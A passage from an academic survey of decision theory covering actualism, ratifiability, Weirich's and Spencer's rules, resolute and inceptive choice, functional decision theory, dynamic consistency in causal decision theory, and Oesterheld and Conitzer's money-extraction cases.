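Strong actualists will therefore say that Stability assumes what Spencer is trying to prove. Spencer looks for independent support in cases about which beliefs are permissible. Suppose someone believes, on good evidence, that a claim is false, and knows that she believes this. She then learns that the claim is very probably true if and only if she believes it to be false. The claim is now likely on her evidence, but it seems she still isn't permitted to believe it, because it would become unlikely on her evidence as soon as she did. Spencer also imagines an honest person who would probably make a good politician, but for whom believing this would be strong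 evidence that it is false. Here too, the high probability doesn't seem to make the belief permissible.

These verdicts are convincing, but they may depend on something particular to belief. A belief should have support for as long as someone holds it, so support that disappears on adoption can't license it. Strong actualists can deny that acts need such lasting support. Spencer also gives an argument that applies directly to acts. If a fact permits an act, it is natural to think that someone could reason soundly from the fact to the act, but nobody can do so when the act would make the premise false. This argument bears more directly on the dispute than the belief cases do, though Spencer admits that it isn't obvious that whatever makes an act permissible must also be a reason for doing it.

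### Permissions that hold only if someone uses them

Stability requires the fact that makes an option permissible to hold if the agent chooses that option, but not if the agent chooses something else. If we don't create Joy, our choice is permissible because it is worse for nobody who exists. That would have been false if we had created her, but then we would not have been using the permission. So the argument does not count against this permission.

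In another parallel from belief, someone believes a claim against her evidence and then learns that it is very probably true if and only if she believes it. She may keep believing it, although she would not have been permitted to believe it if she hadn't already. Spencer also describes a person who can adopt either of two children and would do slightly more good for the second. If parents may give their own child a smaller benefit rather than give someone else's child a larger one, then adopting the first child is permissible only if the person does it. Spencer finds none of these examples irresistible.

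Broome objects that what people ought to do can't plausibly depend on what they do, and this objection counts against these permissions as much as against elusive ones. Bykvist explains the practical worry behind it, which is that someone who already knows what they will do has nothing left to deliberate about. Spencer accepts that deliberation can't always identify exactly which options are permissible. But it can identify the options that would be permissible if chosen, and anyone who picks one of those does nothing wrong. Choosing among them takes an act of will, as it does for a donkey between two equally good bales of hay.

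This answers the worry about guidance, but it also makes stable actualism less interesting in practice. A deliberating agent is left with the options that pass the weak actualist's test, and nothing else stable actualism implies about them can help her decide. Weak actualism gives the same guidance, and its verdicts never depend on the choice, so Broome's objection doesn't apply to it.

### When no option passes, or several do, or only a bad one

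Harper tried to turn ratifiability into a complete rule for choice. As Weirich (1986) interprets the rule in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, the agent discards the options that aren't ratifiable and takes the remaining option with the highest causal expected value at the last moment of deliberation.

In a choice like Paul's or the Mean Demon's, the first step rules out every option. Harper's remedy is to let the agent randomize. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death, who is good at predicting him, will be waiting in the one where he is expected to go. Neither city is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is. The remedy fails if randomizing is impossible or carries a penalty, or if, as Skyrms notes, the predictor can foresee how the coin will land. Harper dismissed such cases as pathological. Weirich thinks that some choices in these cases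 are still plainly rational and that a general rule should identify them.

When several options pass, as in the Nice Demon, Harper's rule can recommend the smaller prize. An agent who is 90% sure that she will take the first act values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so she takes the first and gets 1. Weirich objects that these values are out of date once she has decided, and that she should instead compare what she would expect from each act if she chose it.

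The moral counterpart is a choice between creating Joy and creating Lesserjoy, whose life would be happy but less happy than Joy's. Each option is best on the supposition that it is chosen. Weak actualism therefore permits either, and stable actualism obliges us to create whichever person we do create. Many philosophers think we ought to create Joy regardless. Spencer replies that if we may decline to create Joy and may create Lesserjoy when the two choices are separate, it is puzzling why we may not do both at once. People who are more confident that we should create Joy rather than Lesserjoy can reverse this argument and deny that we may decline to create Joy.

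The worst case for the rule is when only a bad option satisfies it. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) adapts an example from Skyrms in which a very reliable predictor has placed money under three shells.

| Standpoint | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having chosen A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Having chosen B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Having chosen C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only A is ratifiable, but people who choose A get $5. People who choose B or C get $9 and merely wish they had chosen the other of the two. An agent who thinks all three choices equally likely values A at about $1.67 and B and C at about $6.33 each. It is hard to believe that she must take A just because it is the only choice she wouldn't want to revise.

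### Weirich's rule and Spencer's two completions

Weirich discounts objections that lead in a circle. If an option Y looks better than X on the supposition that X is chosen, Weirich counts this against X only if no series of steps leads from Y back to X. Each step must go to an option that looks at least as good as the current one, on the supposition that the current one is chosen. Among the remaining options, the agent takes the one with the highest value on the supposition that it is chosen.

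This rule gives sensible answers in all the cases so far. Paul would prefer refraining if he chose to press, and pressing if he chose to refrain, so both options survive, and he refrains because 0 is better than −88. The agent with the three shells would likewise prefer C after choosing B, and B after choosing C, so it may take either. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has chosen L prefers M, but someone who has chosen M doesn't prefer L, so the rule eliminates L. Weirich also proves that at least one option survives whenever the number of options is finite.

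In ethics, Spencer considers two ways to complete stable actualism. Hardline actualism says that when no option has the highest value both in the actual row and in its own row, every option is wrong. It treats Misery or Moremisery and Misery or Equalmisery as ordinary dilemmas. Hierarchical actualism says that in such cases we should minimize regret, defined as

regret of i = (highest value in row i) − (value of i in row i).

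The regret of creating Misery is smaller than the regret of creating Moremisery, so we ought to create Misery. In Misery or Equalmisery the regrets are equal, so both options are permissible. Paul ought to refrain by the same reasoning, since his regret would be 8 if he does, rather than 88.

Spencer offers these only as improvements on strong actualism and isn't sure that any completion is right. Minimizing regret is a problem in the shells case because it favors A, which has a regret of 0, over the others, which have a regret of 1. Spencer uses the same result as a counterexample to Gallow's regret-minimizing rule for rational choice.

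### Must one quantity always decide?

Most decision theorists look for a single quantity, such as causal or evidential expected value, that every rational option maximizes. Spencer argues that there is no such quantity. One of Spencer's examples also tests the dominance principle that supports the causal answer to Newcomb's problem.

An agent points to a white box or a black box, with either hand, and receives what is inside. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose. She gets an extra $5 if she points with her right hand. The predictor is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hands, but only 50% of the time about people who use their left. Whichever box she points to, and wherever the money is, she gets $5 more by using her right hand. Yet people who point with their right hands receive $15 on average, while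 those who use their left receive $50.

Spencer thinks the agent should use her left hand, and so rejects the principle that nobody should choose a dominated option. This judgment is consistent with a weaker principle, which requires an agent to choose an option that dominates every other. If the black box is no longer available, pointing to the white box with the right hand dominates the only alternative, so she should use her right hand. Pointing to the white box with the left hand is therefore permissible when there are four options but not when there are two. No theory that scores each option independently of its alternatives can allow this. Causal decision theorists will deny that using the left hand was ever permissible, and the argument has no force against someone who doesn't share Spencer's intuition.

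On Spencer's own theory, a quantity can make options permissible only if it can guide the agent. It can guide her only if some option maximizes it now and would still maximize it given that she chooses that option. Of the quantities that can guide her, she should use the one she now expects to get the most value from maximizing. Causal expected value ranks highest by this standard, so she should use it whenever it can guide her.

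When it can't, the agent moves to a coarser quantity. Causal decision theory holds fixed her beliefs about the whole of history up to the choice. A coarser quantity holds fixed only her beliefs about history up to some earlier time. If K_t is a possible history up to time t, together with the laws of nature, the value of X is

U_t(X) = Σ P(K_t) · D(X & K_t)

where the sum runs over the possible histories. The earlier t is, the less she holds fixed. At the far end she holds nothing fixed, and the quantity is evidential expected value. She uses the first quantity in the series that can guide her.

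In Paul's case, the full history determines whether pressing would kill him, and neither option passes. Histories that stop early enough don't determine this, so on the figures used earlier, pressing is worth −88 and refraining 0. Refraining passes at that point, so Paul should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, M passes at the start, so the agent never moves on to a coarser quantity.

With the shells, the answer depends on what the agent expects to do. If she is confident of choosing A, A passes at the start and she should take it. If she isn't, none of the shells passes until the theory reaches histories before the prediction, and she should take B or C. Spencer thinks this is the right result. It will not satisfy Hare and Hedden, who object to any theory on which what people ought to do depends on what they believe they will do.

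The ranking of the quantities is also open to dispute. Spencer simulated 15,000 random decision problems and found that the average score fell at each step from causal expected value to evidential, by less than 4% overall. But the score uses the agent's present probabilities, as causal decision theory does, so an evidentialist will regard the comparison as biased. Oddly, the theory's recommendation can also depend on the order in which predictions are made. In a variant of the pointing game, an earlier predictor decides whether the agent will face a strong or a weak opponent, and under Spencer's theory she should use her right hand. If the opponents make their predictions first, she should use her left. Spencer isn't sure that this is wrong, and describes the theory as speculative.

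### Conditioning on the situation instead of the option

Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, propose a rule that sounds similar. They think people are often unsure of some part of their decision situation, which consists of their credences (degrees of belief), their preferences and the acts available to them. A "self-confident" theory calculates expected value from the agent's credences conditional on the decision situation she is actually in, whether or not she knows what it is.

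An agent following the self-conditional rule judges each option on a different supposition, that the option is chosen, and so uses every row of the matrix. An agent following a self-confident theory judges all the options on a single true supposition. Such a theory can be a version of either causal or evidential decision theory.

The main argument for it concerns bets that an agent can't win. Suppose Jane's credence that it will rain is either 60% or 40%, and she can't tell which. For 25 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains and her credence is 40%. For another 25 cents she can buy one that pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is 60%. If her credence is 60%, she gives the first bet a 30% chance of winning and buys it, but it is bound to lose. If her credence is 40%, the same happens with the second bet. Either way she loses 25 cents. A self-confident Jane would turn down the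 bet that her actual credence rules out and buy the other, which she would give a 40% chance of winning.

Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that someone building a robot that could never be sure of its own credences would want it to choose this way. They admit that the rule can seem mad to the agent following it. For five cents, she will bet her life that a description of her situation is true whenever it is in fact true, even if she thinks it is probably false and expects to die.

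They also apply the rule to Paul, assuming he is unsure how much he wants psychopaths dead. If he does prefer a world without them, he is probably a psychopath, and pressing would probably kill him. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press. He can therefore conclude that he should refrain without knowing which is true. But this solution works only if he is unsure of his own desires. If Paul is already certain of his credences, preferences and available acts, conditioning on them changes nothing. Under self-confident causal decision theory, as under the ordinary kind, he should then press if he is confident enough that he won't.

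## The case for choosing a whole plan and keeping to it

An agent following either of the rules discussed so far judges the options open at the moment of choice. Defenders of resolute choice think the agent should judge whole plans instead.

Derek Parfit gave a standard example. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him home if he will pay a reward when he gets there. The driver is good at telling whether people will pay. Once the man is home, he gains nothing by paying, so a causal decision theorist would keep the money. An evidential decision theorist would keep it too, since he would already know that the driver had rescued him. The driver can foresee this, so he will probably leave either of them in the desert.

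Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, supposes that the reward is $1,000 and that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the man. The chance of rescue is 90% if he would pay and 10% if he wouldn't. Before the driver makes a prediction, the plan of paying is worth 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and the plan of keeping the money is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. Greene points out that this is Newcomb's problem, except that the chooser already knows what the predictor did.

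### Which earlier standpoint counts

Paying looks best only when evaluated before the prediction, so a defender of plans has to say which earlier time matters. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should do A now if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included A maximized expected utility, but he did not specify the time. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser uses the time when they actually resolved on a plan. Greene objects that this doesn't help people who had no warning. The contestant in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the game only after the predictor has acted, so they have no earlier resolution to keep.

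Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory (2010) avoids this difficulty by having the agent follow the strategy that their initial beliefs favour, even if they never thought of it. On one reading, the initial beliefs are the ones the agent would have with no evidence. Greene replies that removing someone's evidence is different from moving them back in time. A hitchhiker without evidence doesn't know whether the driver has already made the prediction. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is still to come, he should refuse to pay more than $500,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000 to him, even if the driver's predictions are nearly perfect.

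Greene's own rule, inceptive maximization, is that an agent should do A if, at the beginning, following a plan that involves doing A would maximize expected utility. The beginning could be the start of the agent's life, but Greene leans towards the beginning of everything, because it seems arbitrary for the verdict to depend on whether a prediction came just before the agent's birth or just after. The agent evaluates plans using their present values and what they now know about the situation, so if the hitchhiker learns at home that the driver was only guessing, he may keep the money.

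The best plan can change over time, so it wouldn't be enough to ask whether a plan was best at some earlier time. Greene imagines two predictors, each 90% reliable. The first gives an agent $1,000,000,000 if it predicts that she will later accept an offer of $1,000. The second then gives her $1,000,000 if it predicts that she will refuse the offer. Accepting is the best plan before both predictions, but refusing is the best plan between them. People who accept usually end up much richer than people who refuse.

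Inceptive maximization differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion that forms by chance causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Greene's agent smokes, because binding oneself in advance not to smoke would not prevent the lesion. The same agent pays the driver, because binding oneself to pay before the prediction would have made rescue more likely. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still object that the rescued man is paying $1,000 for a rescue that has already happened.

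### A decision that causes the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to defend taking L, or "one-boxing", in Newcomb's problem without giving up causal decision theory. He accepts that the act can't affect the prediction, but he distinguishes the act from the decision, the mental state that causes it. If the decision comes early enough, it can cause both the act and the prediction. In that case, a contestant who decides on L causes the boxes to hold more money.

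Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is Spohn's clearest case. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it seems impossible to form the intention tonight. Spohn thinks you can form it, because deciding something includes refusing to reconsider it. On his view, you decide tonight, the scanner detects the decision, and you drink the toxin tomorrow.

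Spohn draws this as a causal diagram with arrows from the decision to the act and to the prediction. To get an ordinary model of the choice, he removes the decision and replaces the two arrows with one from the act to the prediction. The new arrow means only that the act and the prediction had a common cause, though it looks like backward causation. Calculating expected value with this arrow in place favours L.

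The argument depends on the decision itself being the common cause. Ellery Eells suggested that an unknown earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. In that case, once the contestant knows what she has decided, her act gives her no further information about the prediction, and she should take M. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's diagram but thinks the diagram is wrong.

In the usual story, though, the contestant starts to deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn has to say that she was committed to L all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious, because a contestant who finds no such commitment can't create one in time to affect the boxes, and his argument gives her no reason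 to take L.

### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rule that doesn't require an early decision. They treat an agent's way of choosing as a mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. According to functional decision theory, the agent should ask which output of this function would have the best results. Several things may compute the same function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

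They state the contrast with causal decision theory in two formulas. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, P the agent's probabilities, and G a diagram of what depends on what. The expression do(Z = z) means setting Z to z and changing only what depends on Z.

Causal: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), x)

Functional: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

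When comparing options, a causal decision theorist varies only the physical act and holds the prediction fixed, while a functional decision theorist varies the output of the decision function, which changes the prediction too. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a second, opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is 99% reliable, a functional decision theorist values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. In the smoking example, the lesion isn't a prediction based on anyone's reasoning, so varying the function's output doesn't change it, and a functional decision theorist smokes.

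Observations also play different roles in the formulas. A causal decision theorist who sees $1,000,000 in the box treats its presence as fixed. In the functional formula, the observation only determines which output to vary. The agent considers what would happen if her function returned "take both" on seeing a full box, and concludes that the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She therefore leaves the visible $1,000 behind. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker pays even though he knows he is home.

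Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to this behaviour if she had advance notice, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. They add that the correct theory should endorse its own use, and they think theirs does. Causal decision theorists who give the orthodox reply to Newcomb's problem already reject the step from binding to acting, because only binding could cause the predictor to fill the box. The argument therefore works only if subjunctive dependence matters to choice as causation does.

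There is also no satisfactory general method for working out what would follow if a function returned something other than what it does. A function that returns "pay" does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who asks what would happen if it returned "keep" is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares take the diagram G as given, and say that learning to construct it may be the largest open problem for their theory.

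### When good steps make a bad plan

A causal decision theorist might hope to ignore plans and choose well at each step. Arif Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that this undermines the case for taking M. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Ahmed starts from the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed says that whatever supports this principle also supports the principle that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off.

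Ahmed's counterexample to causal decision theory is called Newcomb Insurance. There are two boxes, one visibly empty. The other contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. After choosing your boxes, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

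| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the predictor was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that the predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that the predictor was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that the predictor was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage you should bet that the predictor was right, since it nearly always is. Knowing this, you compare only the first and third rows at the first stage. You should take one box if you are confident that the predictor foresaw that, since you then get $125 instead of $25, and both boxes if you are confident that it foresaw both. But the fourth row pays $50 more than the first in both columns, and the second pays $50 more than the third, so either way you know of a series of choices that would have paid more.

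Schwarz answers that you control only your present choice. The first and fourth rows differ at both stages, so you never have the option of switching to the better series. Similarly, two prisoners who betray each other know that they would both do better if both stayed silent, but neither can bring that about alone. On his view, the original principle is about making the most of the choice you face, so it doesn't support a principle about several choices that you can't make together.

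This is a good answer to Ahmed, but it leaves something unexplained. Your basic desires don't change between the two stages, and you learn nothing about the world except what you did. Under these conditions, one would naturally expect a good plan to be sensible to carry out.

### What a plan has to survive

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes four versions of that expectation. A plan is "choosable" if it would be rational to pick it in a single choice among all the plans.

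| Version | If a plan… | then… |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | is choosable | at each stage, the agent can rationally choose the act it specifies |
| DC2 | maximizes expected utility | each of its acts does too, after the earlier acts |
| DC3 | is choosable at the start | the rest of it is choosable at any later stage, if the agent has carried out the earlier parts |
| DC4 | maximizes expected utility, conditional on the plan | each of its acts does too, conditional on the plan, after the earlier acts |

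A causal decision theorist should reject DC2. In Newcomb Insurance, the plan of taking both boxes and betting against the predictor looks best only to someone who doesn't expect to follow it, such as an agent who is confident she will take one box. If she does follow it, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw her taking both boxes, and the bet will look bad.

An actualist who judges plans by her present probabilities can face this problem. The self-conditional rule avoids it because it tests each plan assuming that she follows it. Schwarz's main result is that a plan that passes this test at the start keeps passing it.

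Let the plan P consist of the acts A1 … An. As before, U_P(X) is the value of X to someone who has just chosen P. Schwarz spells this out as

U_P(X) = Σ_w V(w) · Cr_P(w // X)

where V(w) is the value of a possible world w, and Cr_P(w // X) is the agent's credence in w, given P, on the causal supposition that she does X. The lemma is that if U_P(P) is at least as high as U_P(Q) for every alternative plan Q, then for every stage i and every alternative way of continuing Bi … Bn,

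U_P(Ai … An) ≥ U_P(Bi … Bn)

The proof has four steps:

1. Among the alternatives to P are plans that begin in the same way and differ only from stage i onwards. Since P is at least as good as all of them, U_P(A1 … An) ≥ U_P(A1 … Ai−1 Bi … Bn).
2. Schwarz assumes No-Backtracking: supposing that the agent acts differently later doesn't change what she did earlier. Given P, she therefore remains certain that she did A1 … Ai−1, even on the supposition that she goes on to do Bi … Bn.
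3. He also assumes Similarity: if supposing one thing already makes her certain of another, adding the second to the supposition changes nothing. Supposing only the later acts therefore gives the same credences as supposing them together with A1 … Ai−1.
4. Putting the shorter suppositions into both sides of the inequality in step 1 gives the result.

DC3 therefore holds for what Schwarz calls permissive causal decision theory, which permits any plan that passes the self-conditional test. At stage i, the agent has updated on her earlier acts. If she supposes that she will complete the plan, her credences are the ones the lemma uses, so completing it is still at least as good as any other way of continuing.

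A planner therefore has a reason to adopt the self-conditional rule. If she picks a plan that passes its test, she can judge everything afresh at each stage and still be permitted to continue, so she doesn't need to be resolute. But the result holds only if her basic desires stay the same and she gets no relevant news between stages, so it doesn't cover Bykvist's marriage case. It also doesn't apply when no plan passes, as in Newcomb Insurance. Gallow, commenting on the post, looks for a problem in a case of that sort.

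DC4 is harder to prove because it concerns only the next act, so Schwarz needs two further assumptions. Under Future Determinacy, the agent is always certain what she would go on to do if she made a different choice now. Under Strong Centring, if she is certain she will follow the plan, she is also certain that its next act would lead to the rest of it. Without Future Determinacy, a deviation might be worth more than the plan even though no particular way of completing the deviation is worth more. Schwarz calls such cases "bizarre" and leaves them open.

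### The coin and the two buttons

The permissive rule allows the smaller prize in cases like the Nice Demon. Schwarz prefers a stricter version, best-equilibrium causal decision theory. Under it, the agent must take, from the options that pass the test, one with the highest value on the supposition that she chooses it. This extra requirement breaks some of the links between plans and steps.

Schwarz shows this by adding a coin to Newcomb Insurance. At the first stage, you may let a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor, who otherwise always foresees your choice, can't foresee how the coin lands. If you plan to toss the coin and then bet that the predictor was wrong, both predictions are equally likely and the plan is worth $75. No other plan is worth more, and this is the only one that passes.

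If you face the stages separately, you can do better by taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which has an expected value of $125. The stricter rule requires this, so you can't rationally carry out the only choosable plan, and DC1 fails. DC3 holds, because if you had tossed the coin, betting against the predictor would still have been right. Under the permissive rule you may toss the coin, so DC1 holds too.

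Being able to choose the whole plan costs you $50 here. When you control both stages, you can't stably intend to take one box, because once you intend to, taking both and betting against the predictor looks better, so the box is less likely to be full. Schwarz concludes that you shouldn't bind your later choices in this case, even if you could.

That conclusion assumes that you evaluate plans with the prediction held fixed. An inceptive maximizer evaluates them from before the prediction. At that point, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right is worth $125, and no other plan is worth more than $75. She gets the larger sum by planning. But she violates Ahmed's sequential principle, since she knows that taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have paid her $175. Ahmed's principle therefore does not support this version of the case for plans.

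A second example from Schwarz also breaks DC3. An agent can press one button and then another, and she is certain that a predictor has foreseen what she will do. If the predictor foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. The only plan that passes is to press both, which gets her $10.

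Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither. Stopping there now also passes the test, and it is worth $12. The stricter rule requires her to abandon her plan. The permissive rule lets her continue, but she may then end up with the smaller prize. This case shows that a defender of the self-conditional rule can't always both keep DC3 and require the best of the passing options.

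### What could keep a resolute chooser to a plan

None of this helps the hitchhiker. His plan to pay fails the self-conditional test, because supposing that he keeps the money doesn't change what the driver foresaw. If he is to pay, something else must lead him to do so. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines six accounts of what that could be and rejects them all. His example is the coffee drinker with circular preferences, whose plan to keep A requires refusing C at the last offer, although they prefer C.

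People who keep to a plan they would now prefer to abandon may simply be acting against their preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a full description of the outcomes already includes everything they care about. Or perhaps adopting the plan changes their preferences. But if people have to give up circular preferences to avoid losing money, that supports the claim that such preferences are irrational. Adopting a plan might instead remove the ability to depart from it, but this conflicts with the ordinary experience of being able to break one's plans. Changing one's preferences or removing one's ability to depart from the plan would also be an initial option that the original decision tree didn't contain.

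The coffee drinker might instead have a higher-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that any such preference belongs among their ordinary preferences. The last choice is then between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it". This avoids the loss, but he doubts it is rational to care about the difference, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and the opportunity it was meant to protect is a sunk cost. The last and weakest account is that people should keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. That doesn't help the coffee drinker, who does prefer to depart.

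Some of these objections have less force against the hitchhiker. If he came to prefer paying, that would not show that anything had been wrong with wanting to keep $1,000. But the objection to acting against one's preference applies fully to him.

Gauthier gives the best reply for a resolute chooser, which is that following the plan leads to something better than the agent would have had without adopting it. The coffee drinker keeps A instead of paying for it, and the hitchhiker is alive. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, answers that this comparison is relevant when the agent adopts the plan but not when they carry it out. At the last offer, the coffee drinker's alternative to keeping A is C, and once the hitchhiker is home, the alternative to paying is being at home with the money.

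A resolute chooser can rightly object that this judges the later choice only by the options still available, an assumption they reject. But they still have to explain why a comparison with an option that is no longer available should affect anyone's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares have an explanation for the hitchhiker, since on their view the driver's prediction depends on what the hitchhiker's decision function returns. That explanation doesn't extend to the coffee drinker, because nobody in that example predicts anything.

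Gauthier's reply also assumes that the person who keeps the plan is someone who gained from it. Suppose the hitchhiker has built a successor to handle his money, and it wants to keep the $1,000 and doesn't care whether he lived. A defender of McClennen's view who extends it to successors has to ask this one to pay against its own preference, because of a resolution it never made and a benefit it doesn't value. Gustafsson thinks that adopting a plan doesn't by itself give people a reason to keep to it, and it is even harder to see why a plan adopted by someone else would give the successor one.

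Inceptive maximization and functional decision theory don't require this, because under both theories the later chooser uses its own values. If the successor doesn't value the rescue, a plan of paying for it was never best by the successor's standards, and it may keep the money. But a successor that does value the rescue would have to pay, even if it was created after the driver made the prediction and had never heard of the plan.

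## Sequences of offers that cost these choosers money

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem usually end up poorer than people who take only one, but they can say that the predictor left less in their boxes. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) sought a case where this excuse isn't available. In their example, a causal decision theorist hands money to someone else when he could have walked away and kept it.

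### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. Both think her prediction is 75% reliable, and the buyer has no coin or other randomizing device that she can't predict.

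Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller foresaw him buying B1 and B2, and let p0 be his probability that she foresaw him buying nothing. B1 contains money unless she foresaw him buying it, so he thinks the chance of this is p0 + p2. For B2 the chance is p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1,

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

Whatever the buyer believes, his probabilities that each box contains $3 add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of 50% or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Buying nothing is worth $0, so a causal decision theorist buys a box.

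But given that he buys a particular box, the chance that it contains money is only 25%, so on average the seller gains, and the buyer loses, $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. The buyer will accept this calculation once he has paid, whereas an evidential decision theorist buys nothing because he makes the calculation beforehand.

The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 55% of the time, by putting in $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box still seems worth five cents more than it costs, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some amount works whenever the seller predicts better than chance.

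Deliberating the way Joyce recommends doesn't help. Suppose the seller's errors are split evenly between the two wrong predictions, and the buyer's beliefs settle when he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Each box then seems worth about $0.69 more than its price, so he still has no reason to refuse. If the seller can foresee which box he will pick, the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

With the same assumption about errors, the matrix for the choice is as follows.

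| Standpoint | Value of buying B1 | Value of buying B2 | Value of buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having bought B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Having bought B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Having bought nothing | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

None of these options is ratifiable. Buying nothing isn't ratifiable because someone who has bought nothing should think that both boxes are probably full. If the buyer had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, tossing it to choose a box would be ratifiable, and he would make a profit on average. But the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Tossing would then not be ratifiable either, since someone who is going to toss should expect both boxes to be empty and would rather keep the dollar.

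Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that ratifiability doesn't help here. That is true of the bare self-conditional rule, which permits none of the options, but some of its extensions do better. Weirich's rule ignores objections that lead in a circle. Someone who buys nothing would prefer to have bought B1, but someone who buys B1 would prefer to have bought nothing, so all three options remain permissible. The rule then selects buying nothing, which has the highest value on the supposition that it is chosen. Minimizing regret also selects buying nothing, which has a regret of $1.625, compared with $1.875 for buying either box.

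Schwarz defends causal decision theory along similar lines in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks that if the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer should stay undecided and would then expect to make a profit. If she can foresee it, the buyer has no stable choice, but Schwarz sees nothing appealing in the idea that buying a box is right.

### Paying to cancel Tuesday's offer

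A causal decision theorist might dismiss an average loss, since the dispute is partly about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. They can't just let the buyer return his box for a small fee, because a buyer who expected to return it might not buy it.

Instead, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

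On Monday, the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he pays $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He predicts that purchase as he would any other future event, and he thinks that whichever box he buys will have a 25% chance of containing money. Facing Tuesday's offer is therefore worth −$0.25 to him, so he pays to cancel it, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

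He pays on Monday because of the rule he will use on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist who expected to become a causal decision theorist overnight would also pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's choice, using their joint bank account. If she follows the same theory as her husband, she also pays, for the same reason.

Causal decision theorists accept that their advice changes once the predictor in Newcomb's problem has acted, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the boxes. But in the two-box offer, the seller has made her prediction by Monday. The only change between Monday and Tuesday that could explain why the buyer should evaluate Tuesday's purchase differently is that it has become his present choice.

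He could avoid paying the $0.20 by choosing a complete policy on Monday and keeping to it, since refusing both offers leaves him better off in every state than paying does. This wouldn't help with the original offer, where he makes only one choice. A policy of buying one of the boxes would still seem better to him than buying nothing.

A causal decision theorist could also deny that anyone could set up such a case. Neal (2026) argues this about Newcomb Insurance in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and thinks that setting it up would require something like an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts. The participant must still think the prediction is as reliable as advertised after considering what she knows about her own deliberation. It is hard to see how she could if her deliberation keeps changing direction, and the same worry applies to the buyer here.

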